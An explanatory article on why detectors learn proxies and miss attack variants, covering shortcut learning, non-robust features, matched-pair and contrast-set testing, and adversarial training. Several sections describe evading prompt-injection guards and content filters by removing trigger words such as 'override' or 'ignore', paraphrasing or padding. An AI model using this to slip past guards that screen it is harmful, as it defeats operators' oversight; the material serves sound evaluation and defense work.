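# Why a defense that blocks one form of an attack misses its variants: proxies in adversarial machine learning

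## The property a detector should find and the proxy it learns

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Much of the field concerns detectors. A detector is any classifier, filter or guard that decides whether to flag an input, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner, or a guard model that screens another model's inputs or outputs.

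A detector should find an underlying property, such as malice in a program or harmful intent in a request, whatever form it takes. Its builders can usually describe this property in a few words but can rarely turn it into an exact rule, so they train the detector on examples labeled harmful or harmless. The detector often learns a proxy, a feature that accompanies the property in the training data but that someone can change without changing the property. An attacker can change the proxy to produce a variant, an altered input that still has the underlying property. A detector that relies on the proxy will miss the variant, even if it reliably caught the original.

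### Scores, errors and attackers

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag the input if its score reaches a threshold that the operator has set. A harmful input that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless one that reaches it is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

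Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and when harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms a day, about ten for every harmful message. Operators therefore cannot keep lowering the threshold until the detector misses nothing.

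Neither rate means much against an attacker until someone says what the attacker can do. That statement is the threat model. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, split it into what the attacker knows about the detector, what changes the attacker is able to make, and what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks. A defense built for the wrong attacker gives limited protection, and watching attacks does not fully settle who the attacker is. For linear models, Choi and colleagues prove that if one fixes any two of the three components, some choice of the remaining one makes the observed attack optimal. (A rough guess can still be useful. In their experiments, defenses built on an inferred attacker achieved roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true one would have brought.)

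### The gap, and a marker word

With a threat model in hand, it is possible to put a number on how much a detector leans on its proxies. Write M for the miss rate on harmful inputs as they ordinarily arrive. Now replace each harmful input with the worst variant the threat model allows, meaning the one with the lowest score, and count the unaltered input among the options. Write M* for the miss rate on these. The gap is the rise from one to the other:

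gap = M* − M

The evasion rate, E, is the share of previously detected harmful inputs that pass once altered. Inputs that the detector missed from the start stay missed, so if the attacker always finds the worst variant, the gap equals (1 − M) × E, where M is the ordinary miss rate. A detector that catches nothing therefore has a gap of zero, so the gap is only informative alongside the ordinary miss rate.

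In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. A certain marker word appears in 95 of the harmful messages and in 9 of the 900 harmless ones. A detector that checks only for this word classifies 95 harmful messages and 891 harmless ones correctly, so its accuracy is 98.6%. It catches 95% of the harmful messages, and its false alarm rate is 1%. Judged by these metrics alone, it would usually look like a good detector.

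If the attacker rewords the harmful messages to remove the marker word but keeps each request the same, the detector catches none of them. The miss rate rises from 5% to 100%, a gap of 95 percentage points, and the evasion rate is 100%. Accuracy falls only to 89.1%, because most messages are harmless, but flagging nothing would score 90%. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the score depends only on whether the word is present and so takes only two values. A threshold low enough to catch the reworded messages flags all 1,000 messages.

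Nothing in the original 1,000 messages revealed this problem, and a fresh sample from the same source would have given about the same 98.6%. To find it, a tester has to change the word while keeping the meaning fixed, as in a matched-pair test, or search for the worst variant like an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts to it.

### Why training rewards the proxy

Ordinary training produces the marker-word detector without anybody making a mistake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a simple model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an input x into a number. The classifier adds up its weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, and in the simplest case the loss falls as the weighted total agrees more with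 the label. A feature therefore affects training only through the average of y · f(x), its correlation with the label. The loss contains no term for whether the feature is part of what makes a message harmful.

Suppose a second rule classifies each message by the request it contains and is right about 970 messages in 1,000. The rule based on the marker word is right about 986, so a procedure that selects the more accurate rule will select that one, even though the second rule is better for anyone who expects an attacker.

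Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if its average correlation with the label is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts well on untouched data but fails this second requirement. That is close to a proxy as defined above, though whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are permitted. The marker word is robust if the attacker can only add noise to an attached picture, but not if the attacker can replace words with synonyms.

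*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how models are tested. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and passes a test on fresh data from the same source, but fails when conditions change, whereas the intended rule still works. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network therefore had no way to learn from the data that shape was the intended rule. It learned location, and did no better than guessing once the objects moved.

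Larger systems also learn proxies. One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize hospitals, in part from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The language model BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by picking up on the word "not", much like the marker-word detector. An Amazon hiring tool that had learned to prefer men kept doing so without applicants' names, because it could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Deleting a detector's proxy may therefore not fix it, because other features can carry the same signal.

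Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's preference for the shortcut over the intended rule to the training procedure as well as the data. With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and the usual optimization method favors simple functions. More data of the same kind rarely helps, since a systematic bias in how people collect examples remains in a larger dataset.

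It is easier to know that a model relies on a proxy than to identify the proxy. Geirhos and colleagues held that image networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and color one at a time and found that convolutional networks, a common type of image model, relied mainly on local shape. The results also varied by field, with models for medical images relying on color and models for satellite and aerial images relying more on texture. A developer who removed texture cues because of the earlier finding might therefore have targeted the wrong proxy.

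### Training on images that look mislabeled

Ilyas and colleagues study features that people cannot see at all, unlike the proxies in the examples so far, which a person can see once somebody points them out. They start from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that still flip a classifier's answer. They ask whether those changes exploit random defects in the classifier or something real in the data.

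The main experiment builds a new training set from altered images. Each original training image, say of a dog, is assigned another class at random, say cat. The image is altered very slightly until an ordinary classifier classifies it as a cat, then added to the new set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set consists of ordinary pictures with wrong labels. A new classifier is then trained on this set and tested on untouched, correctly labeled images.

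The new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If the tiny changes were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance, which is 10%. In a harsher version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so visible dog features were systematically paired with the wrong label, and the classifier still scored 43.7%. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a nine-class selection from the larger ImageNet collection, training on the two altered sets gave 87.9% and 64.4%. So the invisible changes carried information that holds for real cats and dogs.

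Two later papers reproduced this result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of medical images and beat chance on all of them. On one set of tissue images, accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for chance.

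Ilyas and colleagues also ran a companion experiment in the opposite direction. They took a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause the most error. They rebuilt each training image to keep only the features this robust classifier used, then trained a new classifier on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they did the same with the features of an ordinary classifier. The attack sizes below measure the total change to the pixels.

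| How the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust features only | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, ordinary classifier's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

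Filtering the data made the classifier a good deal more robust without changing the training method, though how much more is less certain than it first seemed. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with a different kind of attack, the classifier trained on filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy against a weak attack but only 2.0% against a stronger one. Adversarial training kept 61.6% against the stronger attack. Their analysis suggests that the new classifier had again learned non-robust features, in images that were supposed to contain none.

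The table also shows how much proxies help on ordinary data, since adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by more than four points. The drop was larger on the medical images of Mouton and colleagues, from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue set. But when they blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the same test images, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 24.89% and the robust model's only to 45.78%. A team that chooses between the two on ordinary accuracy will choose the model that does worse on degraded images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) also identifies unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead ordinary models and robust models do better.

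### A flaw in the model or a fact about the data

Ilyas and colleagues take the proxy to be a real regularity that people happen not to use. For a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a feature than any other pattern that predicts equally well. They conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people decided which changes ought not to matter and did not include that decision in the classifier's training.

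The other reading is that the fault lies in the model. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the fact that networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition and makes the features overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many overlapping features at once until the small errors add up to a large one. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They also argue that a new model can learn something from the mislabeled images because the perturbations are interfering combinations of useful parts of the original network.

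Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling non-robust features "useful". They trained models on these features by four methods, only one of which used labels, and compared the results with training on the original images. In the worst case, robust features kept 79% of the original performance on CIFAR-10, compared with 31% for non-robust features. This suggests that non-robust features are real but narrow, more like shortcuts for one style of training. Some may not be useful even there. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, tested small drone detectors and found one whose non-robust features did not predict the label under strong attacks.

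The two readings can both be true. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, leaving fewer features to pack together. The weak features had one-thirtieth the strength of the others, however, which made that outcome more likely. Crawford and colleagues ran a more telling test, training four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the attack has probably exploited a regularity in the data, but if their answers barely change, it has exploited a blind spot in the attacked model. Blind spots accounted for 39.6% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by at most 3 brightness steps out of 255, and 0.2% when the limit was 8 steps.

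A blind spot is specific to one model, so a replacement trained from a different starting point may well not share it. But any model trained on the same examples can learn the same regularities in the data, so a variant that exploits them to pass one detector has a fair chance of passing its replacement. Crawford and colleagues tested only changes to pixels, but their results suggest that larger changes mostly exploit regularities.

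Attackers of deployed detectors often make changes far larger than 8 brightness steps, because they need to preserve the harm but don't need to make the change invisible. Padding adds harmless-looking content and leaves the harmful part in place, so a malicious program still runs as before. An adversarial patch is a sticker or image region that the attacker designs to change the model's output, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. A paraphrase rewords a request without changing its meaning.

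## How to check whether a detector relies on a proxy

A matched-pair test shows whether a detector relies on a particular proxy. The tester writes down the property the detector is meant to detect and lists features that could stand in for it. The tester then builds pairs of inputs that differ in one of those features but not in the property, adds a control change, and compares the detector's decisions. If changing the feature often changes the decision, the detector relies on that feature or on something that changed along with it.

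### Building the pairs

The written definition of the property has to be precise enough for people to agree on whether an altered input still has it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. It leaves out humor because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Five annotators judged each test case, and in 99.4% of cases at least four agreed with the intended label. Without agreement like this, a change in the detector's decision might just reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous input.

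Candidate proxies can come from the training data, from the detector, or from people who have seen its mistakes. Li and Liu (*InjecGuard*, 2024) used the data and the detector to study guards against prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of its intended task. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 "trigger words".

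Li and Liu also gave a trained guard every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged was a likely proxy. This check takes little compute, but it finds only proxies that are single tokens. Somebody has to think of the others, such as position, length, format and topic, and interviews can help. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, and several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts in order to condemn them.

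It is hard to change only one feature of a message. Inserting a suspicious word also makes the message longer and perhaps less grammatical, and either could affect the detector's decision. To control for this, the tester can add a third version with an ordinary word of similar length in the same place. If the detector flags messages with the suspicious word more often than those with the ordinary word, length and grammar are unlikely to be the reason.

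A tester can add the suspected proxy to harmless inputs and measure false alarms, or remove it from harmful inputs and measure missed attacks. The second measurement gives the evasion rate for that one change.

### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose a tester suspects that a guard relies on the word "override". The tester takes 100 harmless messages and makes two more versions of each, one with "override" added and one with a control word added. The guard flags 4 of the originals, 18 of the versions with "override", and 6 of the versions with the control word. Because each message appears in all three versions, the tester can also count how many messages changed from unflagged to flagged and how many changed the other way.

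| Change to the message | Flag appeared | Flag disappeared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to "override" | 16 | 2 | 0.0013 |
| Original to control word | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Control word to "override" | 14 | 2 | 0.0042 |

If the choice of word made no difference, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In the bottom row, 14 of the 16 changed decisions went the same way, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which ignores the 84 messages on which the decision stayed the same.

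The bottom row is the best evidence about "override" because it separates the effect of that word from the effect of inserting any word. The effect is 12 percentage points, from 6% to 18%.

Small tests can miss a real effect. Five changed decisions can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if all five are in the same direction, so a tester needs at least six. Testing many words can produce false positives. Someone who tested all 113 trigger words at the 5% level could expect up to about six to appear significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 113, but the result for "override" would then not be significant. It is usually better to retest the most promising words on new messages.

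### Tests of prompt-injection defenses

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for three possible proxies: position, trigger words and topic. The tests covered five guards that screen prompts and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune the language model itself to ignore injected instructions. All the test inputs were harmless, so every refusal was a false alarm.

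They begin with a condition under which they expect training to produce a proxy. Let z be the label, "benign" or "attack", and let φ(x) be a surface feature of the prompt x, such as whether it contains a certain word. The condition is

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The marker word in the earlier example removes 0.38 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. For the condition of Li and colleagues to hold, the surface feature must be much more informative about the label than intent is.

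Taken literally, the condition can't hold if the labels are correct. Correct labels follow from intent, so knowing the intent removes all uncertainty about the label, and no surface feature can be more informative. The condition makes more sense if "intent" means what the model can readily infer about intent from the text. Even then it is probably stronger than necessary, since a detector could also come to rely on a proxy that is about as informative as intent and easier to learn. Li and colleagues don't measure either side of the inequality, so the evidence has to come from their tests.

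#### Position

For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. They counted any response without a recognizable answer as a refusal. These are the refusal rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model and defense | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
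| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama-3 answered 60% of the questions correctly when they came first and 5% when they came second. The undefended models refused at most 4% in either position, but Li and colleagues say those figures come from questions asked one at a time. It is therefore fairer to compare the first and second questions within each defended model.

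Position may not explain the 90% figure. In the Llama-3 prompts, question 1 was in the user's message and question 2 was in a separate field called "input", which these defenses reserve for untrusted data. The method in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make a model ignore instructions in the data part of a prompt, so Llama-3 may have skipped question 2 because of its field and not its position. That would be a different error, but still an error, because the trusted instruction asked for both answers.

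The Mistral prompts don't have this problem, since both questions were in the same instruction, and refusals still rose steeply. Fine-tuning may still have taught the models to stop after one answer. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data without the injected instructions, as a control, could settle this.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence that position matters. In SecAlign's simulated attacks, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a large Llama model this way and another with about half of the injections at the beginning. Without any attack, the first version completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents. It sometimes returned nothing because it ignored the last instruction in the prompt, which was the user's real request. The version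 trained with varied positions completed 84.5%, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 0% to 1.9%. The two versions differed only in where the injections appeared, so position is very likely the cause.

The same kind of mistake can appear in a longer conversation. In an example from *Heads of Security* (2026), a user asked a SecAlign model for a video title and then asked how two programming languages differ. The model responded with more video titles.

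#### Trigger words

For the trigger-word test, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from Li and Liu's dataset, each containing three trigger words. They compared refusals on these prompts with refusals on ordinary harmless prompts from two other datasets. For the guards, they also reran the prompts with the trigger words removed.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
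|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words from a prompt gives cleaner evidence than comparing trigger prompts with ordinary ones. Li and Liu had a language model write the trigger prompts around the chosen words, so these prompts may also differ from the ordinary ones in topic and style. LakeraGuard's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher on the trigger prompts than on the ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered it by only about 11 points. Most of that gap must therefore have come from something other than the trigger words.

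The percentages are out of 113 prompts, so removing the words cut ProtectAIv2's refusals from about 61 to 27 and LakeraGuard's from about 66 to 54. Li and colleagues don't report how many individual decisions changed in each direction, and the p-values depend on that split. ProtectAIv2's would be below 0.001 under any possible split, but LakeraGuard's could be anywhere from 0.0005 to about 0.3, which is a good reason to publish the paired counts.

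Deepset's refusals fell from 99 prompts to 98. This guard also refuses about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, but these words are not the main cause. It may rely on a different proxy, or its threshold may be too low.

Even the removal test lacks a control. Deleting words can damage a sentence, so deleting three ordinary words might also have changed some decisions. Li and colleagues describe a control that inserts a random technical term and state that such terms did not raise refusals, but they give no figures. They also attribute the increase of 40 to 50 points to a single trigger word, although each prompt contained three and the comparison was between datasets.

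Results for a commercial guard may also go out of date. Li and Liu's earlier figures imply that LakeraGuard flagged about 20% of the same three-word prompts, compared with 58.5% in the later study. For ProtectAIv2, whose weights are public, the rate is about 54% in both studies.

#### Topic, and what the tests leave out

The topic test is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3's average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign. They attribute this to topics that were missing from the defenses' training data, but they have no matching scores on familiar topics, so fine-tuning may have made the models worse at everything. Three of the four averages for defended models are also within 0.1 points of their averages in the two-question test, which suggests that position caused some of the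 reported loss.

None of these tests altered an attack, so they don't show how many altered attacks would get through. A guard that flags harmless uses of "ignore" evidently treats the word as suspicious, but it might still catch an attack without that word if other parts of the attack raise the score enough. To find out, a tester would have to remove the trigger words from real attacks, confirm that the attacks still work, and count how many the guard misses.

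Li and Liu found that ProtectAIv2 detected 88.5% of the attacks in one collection and only 8.7% in another. The gap could mean that the guard relies on wording common in the first collection. But the collections differ in many ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing refusals across datasets.

### Contrast sets and functional tests

A tester can also reverse a matched-pair test by changing the property and leaving most of the surface features alone. The detector's decision should then change. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset builders do this by hand. The builders make small edits to an input from the test set that usually change its correct label, and the edited versions form a contrast set around the original. For example, an editor can turn a negative film review into a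 positive one by rewriting a few phrases.

Gardner and colleagues score a model by its consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. Suppose each set contains one harmful message and one harmless edit of it that keeps the marker word. A detector that looks only for the word flags both, so it gets one right in every pair. Its consistency is therefore 0%, even though its accuracy of 50% might suggest partial success.

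Across ten datasets, models at or near the state of the art in 2020 did worse on the edited inputs than on the originals. For film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%. On a task that asks whether a sentence correctly describes two pictures, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was 30.1%. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits did not simply make those reviews harder.

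For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's output while writing the edits, because the set would mostly reflect that model's quirks.

A functional test suite groups test cases by type. HateCheck, a suite for hate speech detectors, has 29 tests containing 3,728 short messages. Eighteen tests cover different ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless message as a minimal edit of a hateful one.

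In a December 2020 test, Google Jigsaw's Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful messages but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Separate tests for different kinds of messages showed where it went wrong. It distinguished hateful from harmless uses of profanity almost perfectly, classifying 100% of the hateful uses and 98% of the harmless ones correctly. But it mostly ignored negation, and was right on only 3.8% of messages that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that nobody in a group deserves to die.

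Results on the harmless and hateful tests have to be read together. Another commercial tool, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of the negated messages right, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught only 9% of the hateful messages.

HateCheck also measures how often a detector misses hateful messages, which Li and colleagues' tests do not. Two detectors built on BERT caught about 90% of plain statements of hatred, but only 44% and 38% of hateful messages with spaces between letters. HateCheck also contains sets of messages that differ only in the group they name. One of the BERT detectors correctly classified 35% of these messages when they named women, and between 69% and 74% when they named any of six other groups. *Multilingual HateCheck (2022)* extends the suite to ten languages, leaving out tests that have no equivalent in most of them.

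Failing such a test proves that a detector has a particular weakness, but a detector that passes may still have weaknesses the tester did not find. Gardner and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues both make this point about their own tests. Passing is even weaker evidence if the developer trained the detector on the published cases, because it may have learned those cases and little else.

### Errors from ignoring changes that matter

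When Perspective flags both a hateful statement and its negation, it ignores a change that alters the property. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call inputs that exploit this kind of error invariance-based adversarial examples. Let D(x) be the detector's decision and o(x) the correct label, as judged by a person. When someone changes x into x*, two errors are possible:

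- Sensitivity error: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x).
- Invariance error: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x).

An attacker causes a sensitivity error by removing the marker word from a harmful message, and an invariance error by making a harmless message harmful without adding the marker word. The resulting message could be the same in both cases. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the errors differ only in their starting point, but a test that starts from only one kind of input will miss some failures.

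To show how much a classifier can ignore, researchers built an image network that can run backward, because each full set of its internal values determines exactly one image. The network used only some of these values, one for each class, to make its final decision. The researchers combined those values from one image with all the ignored values from another, then ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search-based version of the attack produced the same kind of failure in an ordinary image network.

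Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training loss, which lets a network stop after learning a few predictive features. They propose adding a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored values, and training the network so that the second classifier cannot succeed.

Training against sensitivity errors can cause more invariance errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported this for classifiers trained to withstand small changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues then tested it on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). One of them edited 50 digits by hand to look like different digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of human judges agreed on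 a new digit.

One of the tested models had a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated threat model can alter the output for a given input. The certificate covered changes of up to 0.4 per pixel and guaranteed 87% accuracy on the test set. On the hand-edited digits, the model agreed with the human judges only 12% of the time. Its answers stayed the same, as the proof guaranteed, but the edits had changed the right answer for most of these images. On a separate set of automatically edited digits, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, while the models built for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

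The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it alters the digit. Shifting a digit slightly to one side changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same, while a few well-placed strokes can turn a 3 into a 5. If a model ignores only very small changes, an attacker can fool it with larger ones that leave the digit the same. But a model that ignores larger changes will also ignore some that alter the digit.

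A distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve this. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the original classification problem, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by finding the nearest labeled example. The same difficulty applies to text, where removing one "not" can reverse a message and a complete rewording can preserve it. Limiting the number of changed words therefore doesn't guarantee that an altered input still has the property, so someone has to check each one.

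## Retraining on the examples that got through

When variants get past a spam filter, malware scanner, patch detector or guard model, developers usually collect the missed examples, label them harmful, add them to the training data and retrain. The retrained detector usually catches those examples, but it may learn little else from them. Suppose an attacker evades the marker-word detector by replacing the marker word with a synonym that harmless messages rarely contain. After retraining, the detector can classify its new training data almost perfectly by checking for either word. If it learns to do that, it will miss messages that use a second synonym.

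### A training step and the changes it leaves out

Adversarial training automates this repair by searching for new variants at every step of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express its goal as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its label, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and δ is one of them. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

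For an image classifier, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and give each a small random change from S.
2. Work out which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss, and shift all of them slightly. If the total change now exceeds the limit, move back to the nearest allowed image. Repeat this several times.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust θ to lower it.

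The next step searches again, because the changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

A toy detector shows how a training step can change the weight on a proxy. The detector records +1 for yes and −1 for no on whether a message contains a harmful request, contains the marker word, and is long. It multiplies these values by weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, respectively, and flags any message whose total score is at least 0.75. A long harmful message with the marker word scores 2. The threat model lets the attacker remove the word but not shorten the message, so the worst variant scores 0. One training step on that variant, with the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to 1, 0.5 and 1.

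| Harmful message | Score before the step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Marker word removed | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Shortened | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The detector now catches the variant it trained on. But the weight on length has doubled, because the altered message was still long and length still predicted the label, so the detector misses the shortened message it caught before. More training steps of the same kind would lower the shortened message's score further, because the loss does not penalize reliance on length as long as S excludes shortening.

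Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every allowed change to an input, no allowed attack can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover other changes, and it depends on the search finding the worst allowed change, which it can easily miss. For several images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and kept reaching similar losses, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search found the worst change.

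Retraining a detector on the examples it missed gives limited protection, because those examples fooled the old detector and nobody has searched for variants that fool the new one. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a similar problem in a network that interprets error signals from a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker, trained against the updated network, found a different weak point.

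### Robustness to one kind of change

A feature that resists one kind of change can be the wrong feature for resisting another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial dataset in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it.

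Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can move the sum's average from 200 to −200, but can hardly affect the strong feature. If the attacker's changes can instead total at most 2, they can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2.

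Tramèr and Boneh prove that a detector can't get around this by combining the features. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against small changes to every pixel kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between changing the pixels that way and rotating and shifting the image. A model trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy against the pixel changes. Training on whichever attack hurt the model more on each image gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either. Most of the failure therefore came from leaving one kind of change out of training.

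Training a model on both rotations and pixel changes, but not on the two combined, helped less when the attacker combined them. A smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, the same kind of combination lowered a jointly trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

The digit experiments also show that a model can appear robust because the search fails. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against three kinds of pixel change. Most pixels in these images are black, and the model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. A very small change to a black pixel then had no effect on the loss, so the search had no direction to follow, although larger changes within the allowed limits could still fool the model. The model appeared robust to two of the three kinds of change until attacks that did not need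 such a direction cut its accuracy to about half.

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on a visible proxy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, separate core features, which determine the label, from spurious ones, which only accompany it. If a model uses only core features, an attacker with a fixed total perturbation budget can apply all of it to them. When the model also uses the background, the attacker has to spread that budget over more features, which lowers the worst-case loss even though the background does not determine the label.

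This argument applies when the limit is on the total change. If the limit is on each pixel separately, the attacker can change the background without having to change other pixels less, and the model gains from the background only if the background's signal is too large for the permitted change to erase.

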